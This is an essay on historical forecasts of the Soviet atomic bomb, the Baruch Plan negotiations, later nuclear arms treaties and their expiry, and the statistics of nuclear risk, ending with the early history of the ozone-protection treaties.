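The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The table compares that date with what people had expected.

| Forecaster | Made in | Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | By 1948 | About a year early |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 | A year early at most |
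| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | Two years late |
| General Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Late 1947 | Nearly two years early |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | About 1951 | Two years late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to four years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | Four years late |

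Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew more than anyone else on the list, but his estimates were the least accurate. They were also inconsistent. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a peacetime pace, told the House of Representatives in October that another country would need five to twenty, and told the Senate in November that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty if they worked in secret.

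He had reasons for his pessimism about Soviet industry. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives: Industrial Hubris*, describes a meeting on 1 June 1945 at which the heads of the companies that had built the American plants estimated how long the Soviets would take to copy them. The president of DuPont thought they would need at least four or five years to build one plutonium plant, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium without American knowledge. Three years later Groves wrote in a magazine that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even with the complete blueprints at the end of the war. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way you did.

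Groves had also secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, which seemed to support his view. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information generally expected the monopoly to last longer, and that outsiders' shorter estimates were more accurate. The shortage of ore did slow the Soviet programme. But Franck's committee had correctly expected a country as large as the Soviet Union to have uranium, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

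The CIA made the same mistake with better evidence. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, a history in the agency's own journal, describes reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany. By early 1947 the works was sending the Soviet Union thirty tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments were enough to make about sixty tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts concluded that the programme was going badly because they thought the Soviets did not have enough ore for one of that size. Over three years their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as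 the most probable. The agency repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

The physicists deserve only part of the credit for their more accurate forecasts. Gordin points out that industry and uranium were what held the Soviets back, as Groves had expected. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin, who could force a ruined economy to build a bomb whatever the harm to the population. Many forecasters also never said whether they meant a first test, a working reactor or a stockpile. "Five years" was a popular forecast in both 1945 and 1948, so the predicted date moved from 1950 to 1953. A forecast that keeps moving this way can continue to sound urgent or reassuring without ever being tested.

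### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, with no votes against, to work out a system of control. The State Department needed an American proposal to put to the commission. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, led a committee that gave the technical work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a government power authority, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did much of the drafting. The consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which most people call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

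The early steps in making fuel for a power station are the same as the early steps in making a bomb. If each country ran its own mines and plants, inspectors would have to guess what its government meant to do with the product. The consultants therefore thought that inspection alone would never be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease all the world's uranium and thorium (the other raw material for atomic energy) and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

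The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would have a great advantage. Governments could run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would have treated to make it useless for bombs.

Denaturing was the plan's weakest technical point. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could undo it, Groves and several scientists criticised it within weeks, and it turned out not to work. A harder problem was moving from an American monopoly to international ownership. The United States would hand over its knowledge, its plants and finally its bombs in stages, but the consultants did not say when it would stop making bombs.

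The case for accepting these terms depended on forecasts of how long the American monopoly would last. The Acheson-Lilienthal report acknowledged that the plan would end the monopoly sooner, but called this "only acceleration" of a loss that was coming anyway. If the monopoly would last only four years, giving it up was a small sacrifice to prevent an arms race, but to anyone who believed Groves, it meant giving up twenty years of supremacy.

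### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. He kept the plan's basic structure but made its terms tougher when he presented it to the UN commission on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's most famous change was to add penalties. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the consultants had deliberately left them out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violations such as owning an atomic bomb, and he wanted to stop Security Council members from using their veto to escape it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted a simple majority to decide such cases.

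Zaidi and Dafoe list two further changes. Baruch left the mining and refining of uranium to private companies, under the authority's inspection, and he made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. That survey may have been the larger obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out.

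Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the fight over the veto pointless. If a country broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others could respond with anything up to war, and a veto at the United Nations would not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto in such cases was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

### The Soviet answer and the deadlock

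Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a much simpler plan. All countries would agree not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy the ones they had within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm in return for promises that nobody could check.

The Soviets later softened their position slightly. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, warned in October 1946 that they seemed to oppose all verification. In November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, suggested proposing a permanent system of international inspection, and Stalin agreed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, uses cables between the two men to show that Stalin followed the talks closely and edited the proposals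 himself. Holloway warns that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. An apparently reasonable counter-proposal helped him deny the Americans any political advantage from the bomb.

At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so it went no further. Wu (1972) describes the slow end of the talks in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. The Security Council sent the question back in March 1947, and the commission produced another report that September. In May 1948 its members admitted they had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed them to continue, but the talks stopped in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test. The General Assembly dissolved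 the commission in 1952.

### Scoring the claim

The scientists' dates hold up well. The Soviet test came at the end of the three or four years that Franck's committee had estimated. The committee was also nearly right that the race would start the morning after the first demonstration, since Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima. Its estimate that the Soviet Union would catch up in eight to ten years was about right for the type of weapon, because both countries had hydrogen bombs by 1955, but the Soviet stockpile stayed smaller than the American one until the 1970s.

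Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had and kept negotiating for propaganda. If there was ever a chance for an agreement, it probably ended within a year of Hiroshima, three years before the end of the American monopoly, which was the date the scientists were watching.

Historians disagree about whether international control was ever possible. Those who think the United States missed a chance usually look at the period before Baruch's involvement. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), stressed Roosevelt and Churchill's decision in 1944 to reject Bohr's advice, which ruled out cooperation before anyone had found out how Stalin would respond. Wu faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs.

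Others think that no American offer would have worked. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither country was prepared to take the risks that the other required. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) emphasises that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty when he was close to a bomb of his own. The first Soviet reactor started up only in the last week of 1946, so he was less close than that suggests, but he was certainly committed to building one. Looking back forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, because Stalin knew that Truman would not give up his.

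Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and so where to bomb. The Americans also wanted atomic weapons to make up for the armies they were sending home. Only drastic changes, such as equal military power on both sides, might have produced a deal. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

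The evidence is strong that no agreement was possible in June 1946, so Baruch's plan probably could not have succeeded. The evidence is weaker for 1944 and 1945, because nobody made Stalin a serious offer then, and whether an earlier approach would have worked is unknown. Bohr's plan to win Stalin's trust by telling him about the Manhattan Project would have revealed less than Bohr supposed, because Soviet spies had already reported on it.

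Whether the chance could return depends partly on the treaties that came later, but governments have not since come close to agreeing on anything as sweeping as international ownership of uranium. It is also unknown whether acting in time would have changed the outcome. An arms race did follow. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and the world's stockpile had passed 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had tested bombs by 1964. But Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement might quickly have broken down, because monitoring was difficult and a change of mood in the United States or the Soviet Union could have ended it. Franck's committee also thought an arms race would probably lead to nuclear war, which has not happened in more than 75 years.

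### Broad support and secrecy

The plan got remarkably far. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially offered to put its most dangerous atomic plants under an international body and, at the end of the process, to give up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans like this can win broad support when a technology is frightening enough, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical.

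Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took up international control after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. Others backed it because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. Baruch and his advisers were content without an agreement, since they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought that other countries would soon build one anyway. Even Oppenheimer had given up by 1947, when he asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

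Secrecy did harm in several ways. Few people could think about controlling the bomb until Hiroshima revealed that it existed, so most of the planning began after the race had started. Bush, Conant and Szilard believed the Soviets could get enough uranium to build a bomb fairly soon, but rules that confined information to separate parts of the project kept them from challenging Groves. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 bombs, because they did not know how few the United States had. When news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February, people who lacked reliable information were easily frightened, and support for sharing anything with the Soviets fell sharply.

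Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy can sometimes help rivals cooperate, as it did when Nixon opened relations with China. They also warn that their study covers a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They have direct evidence that secrecy distorted American decisions, because the documents show who knew what. That evidence does not prove that openness would have produced a treaty, and their account of Stalin suggests that it would not have.

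### Russell's argument for forcing the issue

People who agree that an opportunity is about to end may draw very different conclusions. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any other country could attack with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". Several generals wanted to use force to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

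The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, wanted the United States to threaten war to bring about a lasting peace under international control. One member of the audience at a 1948 speech remembered him going further. In that account, Russell said that the Soviets would soon have the bomb, and that war would then come sooner or later and be far worse than either world war. He said the only way to prevent it was for the United States to attack first, and that after the Soviets had the bomb "it would be too late". Russell wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war, only readiness to use force if necessary. The difference matters morally, but the threat he supported would have worked only if the United States was prepared to go to war.

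Russell's argument has the same four parts as the scientists' warning. He was right about the date but probably wrong that the United States had an opportunity to act. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the Soviet plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that an attack would probably have led to a general war, in which millions of Soviet citizens would have died and the Soviet army would have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

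The argument also relied on a later war being almost certain. Suppose that attacking at once would kill 10 million people and a later nuclear war would kill 100 million. If the later war is certain, attacking saves 90 million lives. If its probability is 5%, waiting leads to 5 million expected deaths, half as many as attacking. The case for attacking fails here whenever the chance of a later war is below 10%, even if the attack is certain to work. Russell based his claim that war would come "sooner or later" on his reading of history, which gave him no way to tell a 5% risk from a certainty.

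Groves's bad forecast may have helped prevent a war. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for many years had no reason to hurry into a war or to make concessions for a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a more alarming estimate of Soviet progress and better intelligence about where the plants were would have made an American attack a realistic option.

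## Nuclear forecasts and treaties after 1949

After the Soviet test of 1949, the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to trade away. People who worried about the bomb now asked when someone would use it again, how many more countries would build it, and whether smaller agreements were still possible.

Scientists had already shown some skill at forecasting weapons, though forecasts of how people would use them did much worse. In The Spectator in 1954, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow recalled that after Hiroshima his colleagues had expected both halves of the world to own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years, perhaps less. By 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

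### Snow's certainty

In 1960 Snow predicted that at least a few nuclear bombs would explode somewhere in the coming decade. *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018) reports that he called this a "certainty", but his prediction was conditional. Snow told American scientists that governments could restrict nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, and run some risk that the other side would cheat. If they instead let the arms race go on and other countries join it, he thought disaster was certain.

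Governments took a course much closer to the disastrous one. They banned only some tests, France and China built arsenals, and the world's stockpile grew from about 20,000 warheads in 1960 to about 38,000 in 1970. Yet no nuclear weapon went off except in tests. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs blew up and scattered plutonium. Snow was right to expect accidents, but they did not cause the nuclear explosions he predicted.

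The political scientist John Mueller has collected many such forecasts in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) and his 2018 essay. He thinks fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than good.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell | 1951 | By 2000, the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" | None of the three |
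| C. P. Snow | 1960 | Several weapons go off within ten years | None outside tests |
| John F. Kennedy | 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 countries able to make the bomb by 1964 | Five had tested one |
| A scientist Mueller does not name in his preface | 1974 | A nuclear explosion that kills many people every four or five years | None since |
| Hans Morgenthau, scholar of international relations | 1979 | The world is moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war, and nothing can prevent it | No such war |

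Mueller was looking for failures, so we can't learn much from his list about how often nuclear forecasts fail. He quotes one hopeful forecast, Churchill's in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". But he also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who found that in 1950 no American official could imagine a future without a world war. If so, alarm was common among people with access to secret information, not just among writers.

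### How many countries would have the bomb

Kennedy repeated his warning as president, with later dates. When a reporter asked on 21 March 1963 whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy (1963, *The President's News Conference*) answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless the talks succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

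By 1970 there were six nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. India tested a device in 1974, which made seven. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

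The number of nuclear-armed states never reached Kennedy's figure for 1970 or his higher one for 1975. But he said only that it "may" do so if governments failed to reach an agreement. They did reach agreements, so his warning could have helped prevent the outcome he described.

Mueller doubts it. He thinks dozens of technologically advanced countries considered building the bomb, but very few did because it is difficult and expensive to acquire and provokes neighbours. Forecasters had counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that most of them would. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also notes that many more countries could build nuclear weapons than have done so.

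The argument for treaties is that they made it easier for the United States to press allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes in the 1970s, by giving it a rule to appeal to and inspectors to check compliance. It is hard to tell how much treaties themselves restrained countries, because a country that has already decided against the bomb loses little by signing a promise not to build one. Under the scoring rules for heeded warnings, Kennedy's forecast of danger failed, but it is unknown how much he and his successors helped prevent that danger.

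### New openings after 1949

In April 1961, *Scorpions in a Bottle*, in the California Institute of Technology's magazine *Engineering and Science*, summed up a year of seminars on arms control at which Snow had been one of the speakers. It concluded that arms control would become harder the longer the world waited to take it seriously, but this claim did not set a hard deadline.

The claim that delay would make agreement harder partly held up. More countries acquired bombs, and there were soon far more weapons to negotiate over. But it became easier to check compliance. Stalin's government had resisted inspections in the 1940s, and Soviet secrecy was still blocking a test ban in 1961. An American spy satellite had returned its first photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and within a few years each side could count the other's missile silos from space. The arms limits that Washington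 and Moscow agreed in 1972 relied on this instead of inspectors on the ground. Delay had made one kind of agreement possible, but satellites would not have rescued the Baruch Plan because they could not see into a uranium plant.

The first important treaty came two years after the seminars. In March 1963 Kennedy admitted that his hopes of a test ban were "somewhat dimmed". The Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle, but the two sides disagreed over whether there should be seven or three. In August they signed a treaty that avoided this dispute. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

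By September, Kennedy told reporters, more than 90 governments had signed the treaty. He called it a "small step towards peace", which was fair because it ended most radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. A few weeks earlier he had assured doubtful senators that the United States had carried out 97 underground tests in two years and would continue a vigorous programme. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 have been underground.

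The test ban talks began in 1958, and by Kennedy's account the Soviet Union made its concession on inspections in September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, which many people credit for the ban. The crisis, when the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time, probably helped, and it certainly led to the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also followed a shock, China's first bomb test in October 1964. Mueller reports that a high-level committee declared that year that the world was fast approaching a "point of no return" on the spread of nuclear weapons. This was a clear closing-window claim, though it gave no date. Governments opened the treaty for signature in 1968. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member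 promised never to acquire any, accepted inspections, and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has since joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Claims about a window were also used to argue for building weapons. In the autumn of 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and simple calculations suggested that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Bunn and Tsipis write that this "window of vulnerability" became the main justification for two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II, although the calculations ignored large uncertainties. An attacker would have had to launch thousands of warheads together along untested routes, and would still have faced the American submarines. The predicted period of vulnerability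 passed without an attack.

Tension rose again in the early 1980s, and in November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly stated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed the INF Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, as counted under the treaty's rules. Fear may have made both leaders more willing to negotiate, but Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons, and earlier periods of fear had not led to such cuts.

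The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now about 12,000. Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of them. START explains only part of the decline, because it limited warheads on missiles and bombers but did not require anyone to dismantle them. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements rather than a treaty.

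Judging by the record since 1949, the scientists of 1945 were right that their opportunity would not return. But useful action was still possible after the Soviet test, and later treaties removed weapons, cut fallout and possibly kept the number of nuclear powers below ten.

### Treaties that end

These gains have not lasted as well as the negotiators hoped. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking the latter. The conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document in 2015 and in 2022, when Russia blocked the text.

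New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time in decades. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

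The six months produced no successor. Moscow had offered to keep to the main limits, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). Washington declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" because such negotiations take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Both accounts come from or rely on the Russian side, which had its own reasons to blame Washington.

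The expiry shows why it matters what a warning's deadline applies to. February 2026 was a hard deadline for extending New START, whose text allowed no further extension, but not for limiting warheads, because the two presidents could still have agreed to keep the old numbers the next day, and they still can. Waiting is risky because inspections have stopped, so each side knows less about the other's forces, and both could load stored warheads onto existing missiles.

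China is the other difficulty, because its arsenal grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 and it refuses to negotiate joint cuts with countries that have several thousand each. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without saying when, and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

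In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) mocks the three leaders for recycling a vow from 1985. The original vow came two years before the INF Treaty, so such words can precede a real arms agreement. But five nuclear powers, including the United States, China and Russia, also repeated the vow in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

The limits on testing are weak too. In 1996 governments finished negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force. The United States and China signed it but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea carried out the only six confirmed test explosions between 1999 and 2025. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said soon afterwards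 that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### What 81 years without a nuclear war show

Mueller thinks that after so many unfulfilled warnings, "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." Whether those are the only possibilities depends on how large the predicted risks were.

If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *r*, then the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one is (1 − *r*)⁸¹. At 10% a year this comes to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, so we would have been extraordinarily lucky. At 1% a year it is 44%, close to a coin toss, and at 0.1% it is 92%.

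An observer who began by giving each of the three figures equal weight should now give the 10% figure a probability of about 1 in 7,000, the 1% figure about one-third and the 0.1% figure about two-thirds. Survival favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only about two, which is weaker evidence than a single trial at *p* = 0.05.

Of the two surviving figures, 1% a year implies a 63% chance of a nuclear war in the next century, and 0.1% a year implies about 10%. After 81 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 83 chance of one in the next year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 164. Someone who knew only that those 81 years had passed without one could therefore reasonably think the risk was around 1% a year.

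The same arithmetic applies to narrower forecasts. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told members of Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or perhaps 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog, pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and its writer thought 2% more plausible. Nineteen years have now passed without such an explosion. The chance of that is about 1.4% at 20% a year, 14% at 10% and 68% at 2%. This counts heavily against 20% but only moderately against 10%.

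The calculation measures only the average risk since 1945, and the risk in any given year may have been far higher or lower. Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If it was one in three, the crisis alone carried as much risk as 81 years at 0.5% each. The absence of nuclear war so far is also a weaker guide to the future if conditions have changed, as they have now that there are nine nuclear powers and no treaty between the largest two.

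### Near misses

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, replying to Mueller in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, argued that there had been enough near misses to show how real the danger was. Several are well documented. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system in Colorado, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the sensors.

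During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board the submarine, the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo prepared, and Vasily Arkhipov, who was of equal rank, helped to calm him. Other Soviet veterans doubted that the captain had come so close to firing. The story became widely known only in 2002, so there may be other close calls that few people know about.

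Near misses provide evidence about the risk of nuclear war that survival alone does not, but they are easy to misread. Suppose there have been ten serious ones. If each had an even chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 1 in 1,000, so the typical near miss was probably less dangerous than that. If each had a 10% chance, getting through all ten would be unremarkable, with a probability of 35%. Ten such incidents in 81 years imply a risk of about 1.2% a year. That is a guess based on another guess, but it makes 1% a year look more plausible than the absence of nuclear war does on its own.

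Anyone who thinks the risk was much lower than that has to argue that the incidents were not dangerous. This argument has some merit. In 1979 the officers had a second source of information and used it, as they were supposed to. Petrov could only pass a report to his superiors, who would have had to decide how to respond. A false alarm that people catch is evidence of both a fault and a working check on it. The argument is weaker for the Cuban crisis, because neither leader knew what his own forces were doing.

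### The objection that we could only have survived

Some people reply that survival is no evidence, because nobody would be here to observe it if a nuclear war had killed everyone. This argument extends Rode and Fischbeck's point about apocalyptic forecasts to a whole period of history.

The objection has little force because most nuclear wars would not kill everyone. A single bomb of the kind Snow and Garwin expected would leave almost everyone alive to see the forecast come true. Even after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, billions of people might survive. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die in such a war, mostly from hunger, which would leave perhaps 40% of the population alive.

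If there were 10,000 copies of history since 1945, each with a 10% yearly risk of a war that cuts the population to 40% of what it would otherwise be, about two would reach 2026 without a war. Only about 1 in 2,000 of the people alive across all the copies would live in those two. So someone who sees that there has been no war still has strong reason to doubt that the risk was 10%. The table repeats the calculation for lower risks and for a far deadlier war.

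| Yearly risk of war | Chance of 81 years without one | Share of living people who would see no war, if 40% survive one | The same, if 1% survive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 1% | 44% | 67% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 97% | 99.9% |

Even if a nuclear war would kill 99% of people, the absence of one so far would favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 10% by a factor of about 50. The evidence disappears only as the number of survivors approaches zero. The selection effect does weaken the evidence for choosing between moderate risk estimates, but that evidence was already weak.

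The objection is also doubtful for extinction itself. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but it would be foolish to conclude that there was nothing to explain, since the marksmen probably meant to miss. In the same way, a world that was likely to survive explains our existence better than one that was almost certain to perish. The self-indication assumption, which MacAskill accepts and which favours populous worlds, restores exactly the ordinary calculation. People who reject the assumption can still hold that survival is no evidence about the risk of a war that would have killed everyone. But Ord already treats such a war as a small part of the danger, putting the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century at 1 in 1,000.

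## The ozone treaties as a case of acting in time

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are easier to judge than the nuclear treaties, because nobody can measure how much the nuclear treaties lowered the risk of war. Scientists can measure the gases that governments agreed to stop making, and they understand the chemistry well enough to estimate what would have happened if production had kept growing.

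### How the gases destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies 15 to 35 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin and causes skin cancer. At sea-level pressure, all the ozone overhead would form a layer only about three millimetres thick.

Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned anyone, and later put them in spray cans and foams. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, and rain does not wash them out, so they drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

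Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again. One atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Bromine, which comes partly from gases used in fire extinguishers, has a similar effect.

Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds back into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks, creating the "ozone hole".

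### Why timing matters

The two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, stay in the air for an average of about 50 and 100 years respectively. Live Science's *Earth's Future* noted in 2009 that production had mostly stopped some 15 years earlier, but the amount in the air was only beginning to fall.

Suppose a gas has a lifetime of 100 years and factories release one unit of it a year. Ten more years of releases add 100 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 9.5 units, because little of the gas disappears in that time. Fifty years after the releases stop, e^(−0.5), or 61%, of that extra gas is still in the air.

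Modest cuts in emissions do little to limit the stock in the air. About 1% of the stock disappears each year. If emissions have long been growing by 3% a year, the stock is about 25 times the latest year's emissions (1/(0.03 + 0.01)), so the yearly loss equals a quarter of a year's emissions. Governments would have to cut emissions by three-quarters just to stop the stock from growing. If they cut by half, it would keep rising until it had doubled.

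In the same model, each year that governments put off the whole programme lets the stock grow by 3%, and natural removal of that growth takes three years. The gas therefore falls back to any given level four years later for each year of delay, or two and a half years later if its lifetime is 50 years. Stopping helps at any date, so delay makes the problem progressively worse, but there is no hard deadline. The damage need not rise as smoothly as the gas does, however. The Antarctic hole opened around 1980, once chlorine had passed a certain level, and no model had predicted it.

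### From a warning to a treaty

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in *Nature* in June 1974. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Nineteen chemical companies formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

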